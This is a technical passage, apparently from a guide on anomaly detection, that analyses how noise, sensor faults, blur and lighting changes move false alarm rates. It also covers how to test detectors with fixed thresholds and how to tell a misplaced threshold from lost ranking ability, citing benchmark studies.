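Noise that is hard to see in any single measurement can shift reconstruction errors by several standard deviations. Let the score be the mean squared residual over $D=1{,}000$ measurements, where a residual is the difference between a measurement and its reconstruction. Suppose the clean residuals are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$. Each squared residual then has mean $v$ and variance $2v^2$. Averaging 1,000 of them leaves the mean at $v$ but shrinks the standard deviation to $v\sqrt{2/D}$,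 which is 4.5% of the mean. A threshold set for a nominal 1% false alarm rate therefore lies only 10.4% above the mean clean score.

Noise that adds 10% to the residual variance raises both the mean and the standard deviation of the score by 10%. The shift is $d=0.1/\sqrt{2/1000}=2.24$ and the spread ratio is $r=1.1$, so

$$f=1-\Phi\left(\frac{2.33-2.24}{1.1}\right)\approx 47\%.$$

The standard deviation of this noise is only 32% of the residuals' standard deviation. The noise still has a large effect because averaging cancels most of the random variation between clean scores but preserves the increase that all the measurements share. The same averaging lets a detector catch a faint anomaly that affects every measurement.

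The score exactly follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which has a slightly longer upper tail than a Gaussian. Using this distribution gives a false alarm rate of 44%. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of measurements, keeping the nominal rate at 1% and the increase in residual variance at 10%.

| Independent measurements | Standard deviation of clean scores, relative to their mean | Rate from the Gaussian formula | Exact rate |
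|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 47% | 44% |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 98% | 98% |

The last row matches the size of a real score. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) scores pictures of galaxies by their mean squared error over 4,096 pixels and finds a median error of 0.0012. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.011 per pixel would add 10% to that median. But the detector would probably flag far fewer than 98% of the pictures, because some galaxies are much harder to reproduce than others. In five of the eight pictures with the largest errors, two or more galaxies lie close together. Such differences make the clean scores vary more than the calculation assumes, which raises the threshold.

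The 47% therefore holds only if all normal inputs are equally easy to reproduce and the residuals are independent. If the 1,000 residuals were correlated within groups, so that their average varied as much as an average of 50 independent ones, the same noise would raise a nominal 1% false alarm rate to only about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that all of the noise stays in the residual. If an autoencoder copies part of the noise into its output, that part cancels when the output is subtracted from the input. If a tenth of the noise power cancelled this way, the false alarm rate would be 39%. But noise can also disturb the reconstruction and add errors, which would push the rate above 47%.

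### A bound for perturbations of limited size

Sometimes engineers know how large a perturbation can be but not what form it will take. They can still limit the false positive rate if the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input:

$$|S(x')-S(x)|\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. A perturbation of size at most $e$ can raise a score by at most $Le$, so an altered input can exceed the threshold $\tau$ only if its clean score exceeded $\tau-Le$. The realised false positive rate therefore satisfies

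$$f\le P(S>\tau-Le),$$

where $S$ is the score of a clean normal input. Engineers can estimate the right-hand side by counting the calibration scores above $\tau-Le$. For Gaussian scores, the bound is the shift formula with $d=Le/\sigma$ and $r=1$.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, proved a more general result. Conformal prediction is the branch of statistics that includes the order-statistic rule. They allow a share $\rho$ of inputs to change in any way at all, while the others change by at most $e$. In terms of false alarms, their bound is

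$$f\le P(S>\tau-Le)+\rho .$$

The extra term makes the bound usable for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. Engineers can choose $e$ so that the noise exceeds it only once in 1,000 inputs, and set $\rho$ to 0.1%. Aolaritei and colleagues also proved that some shifts in the score distribution come arbitrarily close to the bound, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the perturbation. A particular detector's false alarm rate may stay well below the bound, since there may be no perturbation of size $e$ that raises every score by the full $Le$.

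The bound is most useful when a fault affects few measurements. On the supercomputer node described earlier, every measurement lies between 0 and 1, so one faulty sensor changes the input by at most 1. If the reconstruction changes by no more in total than the input does, the mean absolute error over the 166 measurements changes by at most 2/166, or 0.012. With a threshold of 0.082, the realised false alarm rate is then at most the share of clean scores above 0.070.

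For noise spread over many measurements, the bound is often too loose to use, because it covers the case in which the noise enlarges every residual, whereas random noise enlarges some and reduces others. In the example with 1,000 measurements, taking the square root of the score makes the Lipschitz constant easy to find and changes no alarms, because it preserves the order of the scores. Even if the reconstruction did not change with the noise, the bound would allow this new score to rise by 32% of its typical value. That is 14 times its standard deviation on clean data, so the bound on the false positive rate is 100%. The actual rise is 4.9%, or 2.2 standard deviations.

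The problem is worse for deep networks because the usual guarantee for a whole network multiplies the constants of its layers. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a constant of 1,024. For Gaussian scores and a nominal rate of 1%, the bound on the false alarm rate exceeds 50% once $Le$ is more than 2.33 standard deviations. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using networks with a small, known Lipschitz constant. It also derives worst-case guarantees for an ordinary conformal threshold that hold for every size of attack at once. The approach is more useful to engineers designing a detector than to those who already have one in service.

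### Faults that affect only some inputs

If a share $p$ of normal inputs is perturbed and has a false positive rate of $f_1$, while the rest have a rate of $f_0$, the overall rate is

$$f=(1-p)f_0+pf_1.$$

Suppose 5% of the servers in the data centre develop a fault that raises their scores by two standard deviations. With a nominal rate of 1%, the overall rate becomes $0.95\times1\%+0.05\times37\%$, or about 2.8%. False alarms nearly triple, and two thirds of them come from the faulty 5%. Counting alarms by server would quickly reveal this. The calculation assumes that the faulty servers are otherwise typical. If the fault mainly strikes busy servers, whose scores may already be high, engineers need to calculate $f_1$ for busy servers.

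When inputs shift by different amounts, the overall false alarm rate is the average of their individual rates, not the rate at their average shift. If half the inputs shift by two standard deviations and half do not shift, the true rate is 19%, but applying the formula to the average shift of one standard deviation gives 9.2%.

A mixture can also describe noise that reaches every input but affects the scores unevenly. When Yun and colleagues added strong random noise to images, the false positive rate rose by 11 to 12.5 percentage points at every nominal rate they tested from 1% to 25%, roughly as if one image in eight always set off an alarm and the others scored as before. If the scores were Gaussian and the noise shifted them all by the same amount, a shift large enough to explain the rise at a nominal 1% would produce a false positive rate of 32% at a nominal 5%, where they measured 17.5%.

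### One bad reading in many windows

Many detectors for time series score a window, which is a run of consecutive readings. The stride is the number of steps between the start of one window and the next. When windows overlap, a single bad reading enters all the windows that cover it. With windows of length $w$ and a stride of $s$, a disturbance that lasts $b$ steps enters about

$$\frac{w+b-1}{s}$$

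windows. A one-step spike therefore enters 50 windows of length 50 at a stride of 1. If it is large enough to set off an alarm in each, one bad reading causes 50 false alarms in a row. On a server that reports every five minutes, they would continue for about four hours.

*Robustness and Performance Comparison of Generative AI Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Park and Min, 2025) used windows of this length and stride to test detectors trained on clean server data. The longest block of missing values lasted 30 steps and would overlap 79 windows. The longest frozen reading lasted 60 steps and would overlap 109.

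If each reading has an independent probability $q$ of being a spike, the share of windows of length $w$ with at least one spike is $1-(1-q)^w$. One spike per 1,000 readings affects 4.9% of windows of length 50 and 18% of windows of length 200. If every affected window of length 50 sets off an alarm, the mixing formula gives a false alarm rate of 5.8% instead of the nominal 1%. The score averages over more readings in a longer window, which dilutes each spike, so a moderate spike may set off no alarms.

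A longer stride reduces the number of alarms but not the false positive rate. At a stride of 5, a spike enters only ten windows, but the detector also scores a fifth as many windows. This is consistent with the modest differences Park and Min found between strides of 1 and 5.

Spikes harmed detection more than any other single type of fault in their tests. At the highest intensity, two detectors based on transformers, a type of neural network, had an AUROC close to 0.55 and an F1 below 0.10. The low AUROC means that the spikes made normal and anomalous windows hard to tell apart, in addition to pushing normal windows over the threshold.

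Software can merge consecutive alarms into one event, so that an analyst checks a spike once instead of 50 times. But a real anomaly that begins during those four hours may be merged into the same event and missed. Overlap also multiplies correct detections, because Park and Min label a window anomalous if any of its time steps is anomalous. A one-step anomaly can therefore count as 50 correct detections, so rates based on windows don't measure the number of incidents.

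### Perturbations that lower the score

Some perturbations lower the score, so $d$ in the formula is negative. Take the data centre with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% and a detector that catches 90% of anomalies. Suppose that normal and anomalous scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and that a perturbation lowers every score by one standard deviation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
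| False positive rate | 1% | 0.044% |
| False alarms a day | 9,990 | about 440 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 61% |
| Anomalies missed a day | 100 | 389 |

Precision rises from 8% to 58%, so the detector appears to have improved even though it misses almost four times as many anomalies. The change triggers no alarm, so engineers will notice it only if they watch for an unexplained fall in the scores or in the number of alarms.

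Smoothing can lower a reconstruction error because it removes fine detail, the hardest part of an image for the network to reproduce. *FAIR* (2023), a paper on industrial inspection, compared normal MVTec AD photographs with their reconstructions at different spatial frequencies. The match was best at low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and generally worsened towards high frequencies, which carry edges and texture.

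Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained several models on sharp images and tested whether reconstruction error could identify degraded ones. One was a variational autoencoder, which tends to lose fine detail because of how its training constrains the compressed representation. Under the strongest blur, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the error is smaller, rose from 27.59 to 37.01 decibels, so the squared error was nearly nine times smaller. Across seven blur settings, the AUROC averaged 0.133, so a blurred image had a lower reconstruction error than a sharp one about 87% of the time. With added noise, the same model had an AUROC of 0.998.

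The effect also depends on the model. A plain autoencoder reproduced sharp and blurred images almost equally well, at 63.04 and 62.72 decibels. Yamaç and colleagues trained another version to keep its output away from artificially degraded inputs, and it had an error almost 20 times larger on the blurred images. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the type of perturbation alone whether scores will rise or fall.

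In that experiment the blur was the anomaly, but a production-line camera that drifts out of focus could lower the scores in the same way. If the blur reduced a defective product's error ninefold, a defect that would have scored five times the threshold would pass inspection. Blur would probably hide fine scratches more than large stains, because it removes only high frequencies, and *FAIR* found that defects cause errors across all frequencies.

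Weak noise may lower scores as well. In a test by Yun and colleagues, a threshold that flagged 50% of clean images flagged 41% after they added slight random noise. Part of the drop may come from how they selected images. They kept only those that the classifier still labelled as before, which probably excluded many borderline cases.

A low reconstruction error means only that an input is easy to reproduce, which can be true of an anomaly even without a perturbation. *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (2024) cites a model trained on handwritten 7s that sometimes reproduced 4s better than 7s. Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and found that it reproduced 1s with little error.

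A change in operating conditions can also reverse the ranking of faulty and healthy machines. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, trained autoencoders on a healthy electric motor running with no load or at 25% load, then tested them on detecting a broken rotor bar at higher loads. The best autoencoder that used a single type of sensor had an AUROC of 0.43 at 75% load and 0.24 at full load, so the damaged motor usually scored lower than the healthy one. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show whether the fault would have raised no alarms or raised some alongside many false ones.

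Frozen sensors can hide faults in two ways. A constant is easy to reproduce, so a detector that judges each sensor only by its own history may give it a low score. A frozen sensor also cannot record a new fault. A temperature sensor stuck at 60 degrees will still read 60 when the processor overheats. A detector that compares several sensors may notice the mismatch, but only if the fault affects the others. In Park and Min's tests, the length of the freeze (10, 30 or 60 steps) made little difference to detection. They report F1 and AUROC but not the anomaly scores, so it is unclear whether the scores fell.

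Software that fills gaps with plausible values has a similar effect. In the example with 1,000 measurements, suppose 100 are missing and the software replaces them with values that the model reproduces perfectly. The mean score falls by 10%, and the false positive rate drops from 1% to less than one in a million. An anomaly that added 10% to the variance of every residual would set off an alarm 47% of the time with complete data, but only 0.7% of the time with the gap filled. Averaging the error over only the 900 real measurements prevents this drop in the mean score, but it cannot reveal an anomaly confined to the missing ones.

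## Testing a detector when only the test inputs are altered

Such calculations rely on estimates of how far the scores will move. Engineers can measure the false alarm rate directly by altering only the inputs to a finished detector and counting the false alarms. They first have to decide which alarms count as false.

### Deciding which alarms are false

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 readings from healthy machines and 100 from faulty ones. In 500 of the readings from healthy machines, one sensor has failed. The detector flags 400 of those 500, 95 of the other 9,500 readings from healthy machines, and 90 of the 100 from faulty machines, for a total of 585 alarms. Whether the 400 alarms on readings with a failed sensor are false depends on the detector's purpose.

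| | Used to find machine faults | Used to monitor data quality as well |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 495 | 95 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 82% |
| Precision | 15% | 84% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

The detector and its alarms are the same in both columns. Leaving the 500 readings out of the count would give a third precision, 49%, which doesn't measure performance at either job. Engineers should therefore choose the definition before the test, based on who will receive the alarms, and report both columns if both groups will.

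The label "normal" can also change while the object stays the same. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) simulates a manufacturer that relaxes its specification. The paper relabels half the images of a defect type called "broken" as normal and adds them to the training data. Flagging such parts, which was correct under the old specification, would be an error under the new one.

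An alarm on a photograph of a scratched part counts as a true positive even if noise alone would have set it off, so the detector may not have responded to the scratch. One check is whether the highest-scoring part of the image overlaps the defect, but this can happen by chance. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested three detectors on unaltered photographs of small defects, taken with three optical techniques. The detectors raised 378 alarms, and in 230 of these the highest-scoring area overlapped the marked defect. To measure how often this would happen by chance, Deng compared each image's scores with the defect outlines from other images. In eight of the nine combinations of detector and technique, the wrong outlines matched about as often as the right ones. In one of these eight, 68.7%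 of images had both an alarm and an overlap with the right outline, compared with 68.0% for the wrong outlines. The defects apparently tended to appear in similar places. The overlap was more informative on a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, where one detector's figures were 26.0% for the right outlines and 5.8% for the wrong ones.

### Freezing the detector and altering the inputs

The model, the preprocessing and the threshold should be final before anyone alters a test input. Preprocessing is the easiest of these to overlook. If the test software rescales each batch of readings by the batch's own mean and spread, it removes a constant offset that would have reached a detector with fixed scaling. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) also criticise image-inspection researchers who stop training when the test results are best, and those who crop the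 borders of test images. Cropping removes places where false alarms could occur and hides any defects there.

The test should apply the alteration at the same point in the data processing where the real fault would occur. A temperature sensor that averages 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 5 is 12 standard deviations below its average when it returns 0. If the test software first standardises the reading and then sets it to 0, the sensor appears to read exactly 60 degrees, which makes the fault look very mild. A run with the alteration strength set to zero is a useful control because it should produce exactly the same alarms as the unaltered inputs. If it doesn't, the test software is changing something else, for example by compressing images when it saves them.

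Testing an alteration at only one severity gives little idea of the level at which a detector starts to fail. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023), an early test of this kind, applied brightness changes, contrast changes, blur and noise to photographs, each at one severity per dataset. Testing a range of severities, from barely visible to severe, shows whether the false alarm rate climbs steadily or jumps. Engineers can then compare the results with the disturbances they expect in use.

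Engineers should alter normal and anomalous inputs separately. With a fixed threshold, the false positive rate depends only on the normal inputs and the true positive rate only on the anomalies, so engineers can measure each rate separately. The AUROC depends on both groups and can fall just because one is noisy and the other is clean.

In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tested two versions of a detector on photographs of bottles from MVTec AD. The basic version, which compares image patches with stored normal ones as PatchCore does, had an AUROC of 1.00 on clean images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowered this to 0.74 when only the normal test images were noisy and to 0.73 when all the test images were. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on clean bottles flagged every noisy normal bottle. The other version, which discounts disturbances spread widely across the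 image, flagged only 5% of those bottles.

The 100% rate may be specific to bottles. For four other products, the same noise lowered the basic detector's average AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.988, although Muhamath gives no false positive rates for them. Even without noise, the modified version did worse than the basic detector on those products, with an average AUROC of 0.913. Muhamath developed it using labelled bottle images, so its result on bottles probably overstates how well it works.

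### Repeats, intervals and alarm counts

A result can depend on the random noise and on which images are chosen for calibration and testing. Deng repeated the whole procedure with three random divisions of the data, setting each threshold from 150 normal images by the Neyman-Pearson rule. For one detector with an average AUROC of 0.974, the AUROC varied by about 0.006 between divisions, but the share of defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The threshold depends on a few of the highest calibration scores, and many defects evidently scored close to the threshold.

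The false positive rate also varied between divisions of the data. The rule was meant to keep it below 10% with 95% confidence, but one detector's rate on magnetic tiles ranged from 4.8% to 12.3%. Testing on a single division could therefore have put the rate well below the limit or above it.

The test images themselves add uncertainty. If $x$ of $m$ independent normal inputs set off an alarm and $\hat f=x/m$, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate is

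$$\frac{\hat f+\dfrac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler interval of $\hat f$ plus or minus two standard errors, it gives sensible answers when there are no alarms or when every input sets one off. MVTec AD has only 20 normal test images of bottles. All 20 alarms give an interval of 84% to 100%, so the conclusion that noise floods the basic detector is safe. One alarm in 20, as with the modified version, gives an interval of 1% to 24%, which is weak evidence that the rate stayed near 5%.

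Adding random noise ten times to each of 20 bottles produces 200 results, but the sample size is still 20. Deng had 1,080 results from three detectors and three divisions of the data, and treated them as a sample of 120 images. Engineers can do the same by averaging the results for each input before calculating a confidence interval. For overlapping windows of machine data, a whole day or machine is a safer unit than a single window.

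The Wilson interval is calculated for a fixed threshold, so it leaves out the variation that comes from calibration. To measure that variation, engineers need to repeat the test with new calibration sets and report the spread of the results separately.

For each type and strength of alteration, a useful report gives the number of normal inputs, the number that set off alarms, the resulting rate with its uncertainty interval, and the same figures for anomalies. It should also convert the rates into the expected number of alarms a day. If $N_0$ normal inputs and $N_1$ anomalies arrive each day, this is $N_0f+N_1t$, where $f$ and $t$ are the false and true positive rates.

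Some industrial measures look like fixed-threshold results, but their threshold changes with the test data. For example, Baitieva and colleagues report the share of good parts that pass when the detector misses 2% of bad ones. On a set of 5,000 production images, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0% but passed only 16.5% of good parts at that setting. Like the best F1, this measure uses labelled test data to set the threshold, so each alteration of the images would lead to a new threshold.

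### Noise and corruption in a detector of adversarial images

Yun and colleagues kept their threshold fixed and altered only the test images. Their detector is meant to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool a classifier, so alarms on harmless noisy images count as false alarms.

The detector combines two measurements of the classifier. For the first, small auxiliary networks estimate the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last inner layer, and attacks tend to cause large errors at a few layers. For the second, the detector transforms the image slightly and compares the change in the classifier's answer with the change in its inner layers. It then converts each measurement to a standard Gaussian scale, based on its rank among normal images, and adds the squares of the two values. Squaring makes an unusually low measurement raise the score as much as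 an equally unusual high one, so even an alteration that makes an image easier to reconstruct could set off alarms.

In one test, Yun and colleagues added random noise to images from CIFAR-10, a public dataset of small photographs showing ten classes of object. Noise of 8/255 is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the actual false positive rates.

| Rate on clean images | Noise of 4/255 | Noise of 8/255 | Noise of 32/255 |
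|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 22.2% |

Weak noise barely changed the rate or slightly lowered it. The three noise strengths leave a wide gap between 8/255 and 32/255, so engineers could not tell from them how much noise the detector tolerates.

The test left out images whose predicted class changed, so these rates are probably too low for noisy images in general. Suppose the strongest noise changed the class of 20% of images and the detector flagged half of those. The rate for all noisy images would then be $0.8\times17.5\%+0.2\times50\%$, or 24%. Alarms on images that noise caused the classifier to misread are useful to someone who wants correct classifications, but they are false alarms to someone looking for attackers.

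Yun and colleagues ran a separate test of five alterations. They used separate sets of images for each step: 40,000 to fit the auxiliary parts of the detector, 5,000 to establish the ranks, 5,000 to calibrate the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and 5,000 for testing. The detector flagged 279 of the clean test images, or 5.6%. The researchers then altered the calibration images in the same way as the test images and set a new threshold for each alteration, without changing the detector. The Wilson intervals below are calculated from the published rates.

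| Alteration | Original threshold | 95% interval | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 4.6–5.9% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.1–5.3% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.8–7.2% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 33.7–36.3% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 77.6–79.9% | 4.9% |

Pixelation, which replaces fine detail with larger blocks of colour, harmed the detector far more than blur did. Although both remove detail, the result for one would have been a poor predictor of the result for the other. At a site that checks 100,000 harmless images a day, pixelation would raise daily false alarms from about 5,600 to 78,800.

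The effect of blur is less certain. It raised the number of flagged images from 279 to 323, and since the same 5,000 images appear in both counts, the uncertainty depends on how many changed sides. If $b$ images set off an alarm only when altered and $c$ only when clean, the change in the rate among $m$ images and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{m}}.$$

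If blur added 44 alarms and removed none, the rise would be 0.88 percentage points with a standard error of 0.13. If it added 244 and removed 200, the rise would be the same, but the standard error would be 0.42 and the evidence for a rise much weaker. Publishing both counts, $b$ and $c$, would show how strong the evidence is and require no new experiments.

Recalibration brought all five false positive rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. This was expected because the altered calibration and test images were exchangeable. Even a detector that gave every image a random score would have returned to about 5%. An experiment must also measure how many attacks the new threshold catches to show that the recalibrated detector is useful. Yun and colleagues report this for a different experiment, which pools several harmless alterations in one calibration set, but not for these five alterations. On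 clean images, the detector caught between 85% and 99% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, depending on the method of attack.

The detector will probably miss more attacks under pixelation, because the threshold must rise a long way to reduce false alarms from 79% to 5%, and any attack that scores between the old and new thresholds will pass. The ranking step may make this worse, because it gives the same capped value to every image whose measurement exceeds those of all 5,000 reference images, however far it exceeds them. A badly pixelated image and an attack could therefore look the same on that measurement.

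### Sensor faults in industrial data

In *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven machine datasets. Five are public, including SMD and records from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The other two come from a steam turbine and nuclear turbogenerators. The researchers trained every detector only on normal data.

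The researchers chose each threshold on validation data and fixed it before testing. They set the strength of the alterations the same way, scaling it to the normal variation in each dataset. They argue that nobody can recalibrate a detector at the moment a sensor fails, so a realistic test should not allow it.

The alterations were random noise, gradual drift and dead sensors. The noise test added a Gaussian error to every measurement at every time step. The drift test multiplied readings by a factor that changed linearly or logarithmically over the window. The sensor-failure test set a random 10% of the sensors to zero and rescaled the rest. It appears to have done so after the data were standardised. If so, a dead sensor would have shown its training average, and the test would have been milder than it sounds.

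The original labels were unchanged, so an alarm caused by a dead sensor during normal operation counted as a false alarm. The results are therefore more useful to a plant operator looking for attacks or machine faults than to a technician looking for broken sensors.

Noise affected similar detectors very differently on SWaT, as the F1 scores show.

| Detector | Type | Clean | With noise | Relative change |
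|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBAD | Graph autoencoder | 0.804 | 0.677 | −16% |
| STGAT-MAD | Graph attention | 0.759 | 0.680 | −10% |
| USAD | Adversarial autoencoder | 0.763 | 0.755 | −1% |
| MTAD-GAT | Graph attention with forecasting | 0.762 | 0.756 | −0.8% |

GBAD scored highest of the four on clean inputs and lowest on noisy ones. The researchers treat differences of up to 0.01 or 0.02 across three random seeds as insignificant, so the small changes in the last two rows may be due to chance.

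The type of fault and the dataset mattered as well. GANF, which estimates how probable each reading is, fell only from 0.795 to 0.783 under logarithmic drift on SWaT, but close to zero on a small water-circulation rig. On SMD, drift combined with dead sensors lowered one detector's F1 from 0.720 to 0.711 and left another slightly higher than before. Switching off a single misleading sensor raised GBAD's F1 from about 0.38 to 0.58 on industrial data. (The paper attributes this to the turbogenerators, but the starting score matches its results for the steam turbine.)

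GBAD's fall in F1 on SWaT could come from false alarms or missed anomalies. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 84%, and 12.14% of the SWaT test data are anomalous. If that share also holds for the scored windows and noise left the true positive rate unchanged, the false positive rate must have risen from about 3.4% to 8.9%. But F1 would fall by the same amount if the false positive rate stayed at 3.4% and the true positive rate dropped from 84% to 64%. More false alarms would require more people to check them, while more missed anomalies would mean that more attacks go unnoticed.

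F1 can also make a poor detector look robust when anomalies are common. In TEP, a simulated chemical plant, 70% of the data are anomalous, so a detector that raised an alarm on every window would have an F1 of 0.82. Zhevnenko and colleagues report that the THOC detector's F1 on TEP stayed at about 0.90 under noise, with a true positive rate near 100%. Those figures imply that THOC flagged roughly half of the normal windows. Anomalies are rarer in SWaT and in WADI, a water-distribution test system, and noise reduced THOC's F1 on these datasets by 45% to 70%.

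### Inspection under changed lighting

MVTec AD 2 is a public image-inspection dataset that includes real changes in lighting. It covers eight kinds of product, with defect-free training and validation images taken under regular light. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that used two of the dataset's test sets. One shows products under regular light, and the other shows the same scenes under a random choice of four to six lighting conditions. The difference between the two results therefore comes from the light, not from harder defects. However, the comparison understates the effect of new lighting because the second set still includes some images under regular light.

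Entrants had to submit a final decision for every pixel, which required a threshold. The score is the F1 for pixels, in per cent.

| Method | Regular light | Mixed light | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (challenge winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| RoBiS (second place) | 51.0 | 46.5 | 9% |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |

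Three of the four older methods in the lower rows lost about half their score. PatchCore's score fell by a smaller proportion, but it was already so low that the small fall is not evidence of robustness. RoBiS and several other entrants had varied the appearance of their training images to prepare for different lighting, so their detectors were less likely to flag a change in lighting as a defect.

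These results use a chosen threshold, but it was not always fixed on clean data. The rules required training on normal images only and did not otherwise restrict the methods. *SuperAD* (2025), the fourth-placed entry, tuned its threshold on the labelled public test images. According to MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, those images cover every lighting condition, so the tuning included the changed lighting. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry to the next challenge, used its scores on the public images to judge the method but not to set thresholds automatically.

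Pixel F1 also doesn't measure how many good products are rejected. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn that changes in lighting can cause false rejections, but the halved scores could equally reflect missed defects. *SuperAD* cites a 51% fall for MSFlow in another measure of how well the detector locates defects, the area under a curve drawn over many thresholds, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the whole loss.

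In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) separated the results of a more recent detector, INP-Former, by lighting condition. They used measures that do not depend on a threshold and caution that some groups have only 4 to 12 normal images. Such groups are too small to measure a false positive rate. Even if no normal image set off an alarm, the Wilson interval would extend to 24% with 12 images and to 49% with 4. Over all lighting conditions, the detector's AUROC was 63.4%, compared with 99.7% on the original MVTec AD, so its scores separated good products from bad poorly even before a threshold was applied.

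Artificial brightness changes can't fully replace new photographs taken under different lighting. In the test by Yun and colleagues, a brightness change left the false positive rate at 5.2%, but real lamps also create shadows and reflections. MVTec AD 2 includes sheet metal that reflects like a mirror and glass vials that bend light, and scaling the pixel values reproduces neither effect.

An inspection team can measure the false rejection rate directly by setting the threshold on defect-free products under regular light, then photographing other defect-free products under each light it expects and counting the rejections. To show with 95% confidence that the rate under one light is below 5%, the team would need 59 different defect-free products if the detector rejects none (the same minimum as for calibration) and 93 if it rejects one.

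## Telling a misplaced threshold from lost detection ability

A large number of false alarms can come from a threshold failure or a ranking failure. In a threshold failure, normal and anomalous scores have shifted by a similar amount. Anomalies still score higher than normal inputs, so setting a new threshold is enough to restore the detector. In a ranking failure, the perturbation has made the two groups of scores overlap, and any threshold that catches most anomalies also flags a large share of normal inputs.

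### Two failures with the same false alarm rate

The table shows a detector with a threshold of 9, tested on ten normal inputs and four anomalies. One perturbation adds 6 to every score, and another mixes the scores.

| | Clean | All scores raised by 6 | Scores mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 1, 2, 3, … 10 | 7, 8, 9, … 16 | 4, 6, 8, … 22 |
| Anomaly scores | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 18, 20, 22, 24 | 7, 11, 17, 21 |
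| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate at the old threshold | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| True positive rate at the old threshold | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| New threshold for a 10% false positive rate | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| True positive rate at the new threshold | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Both perturbations cause the same large increase in false alarms at the old threshold. After the first, a threshold of 15 fully restores the detector's performance. After the second, the threshold that brings false alarms back to 10% catches one of the four anomalies, and a threshold low enough to catch all four also flags 80% of the normal inputs.

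Engineers with labelled test data can measure a misplaced threshold and lost detection ability separately. The false positive rate at the old threshold shows how badly placed it is. They can then set a new threshold that gives the original false positive rate, and measure the true positive rate there to see how much detection ability is left. Many perturbations both misplace the threshold and reduce detection ability.

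*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) gives an example of an almost complete ranking failure caused by a change of dataset rather than by noise. Detectors of unusual events in surveillance video had an average equal-error rate of 0.349 on the datasets used to train them. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of anomalous frames missed equals the share of normal frames flagged. On other datasets it rose to 0.502, about the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing. On those datasets, a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames produced a median of 32,456 false alarms an hour. That is about 90% of the 36,000 frames in an hour of video at ten frames a second, which is also the share that random scores would flag.

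A detector with a high AUROC ranks anomalies well overall but can still catch few of them when the permitted false positive rate is low, as *RankShift* (2026) explains for anomalies in computer logs. If normal and anomalous scores are Gaussian with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate. At the 0.05% rate that the five analysts in the data centre could handle, it catches 17%.

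The AUROC also doesn't show how far the scores can move before a fixed threshold fails. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) notes that an AUROC of 1.0 is possible with either a tiny or a wide gap between normal and anomalous scores. In the example, the clean gap runs only from 10 to 12. If the anomalies had scored 112 to 118, the AUROC would be the same, but a threshold of 60 would still have made no errors after the shift of 6. The paper proposes a measure that adds up the separation between the two score distributions over a range of thresholds that engineers could choose from normal data.

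### When machines or operating conditions shift by different amounts

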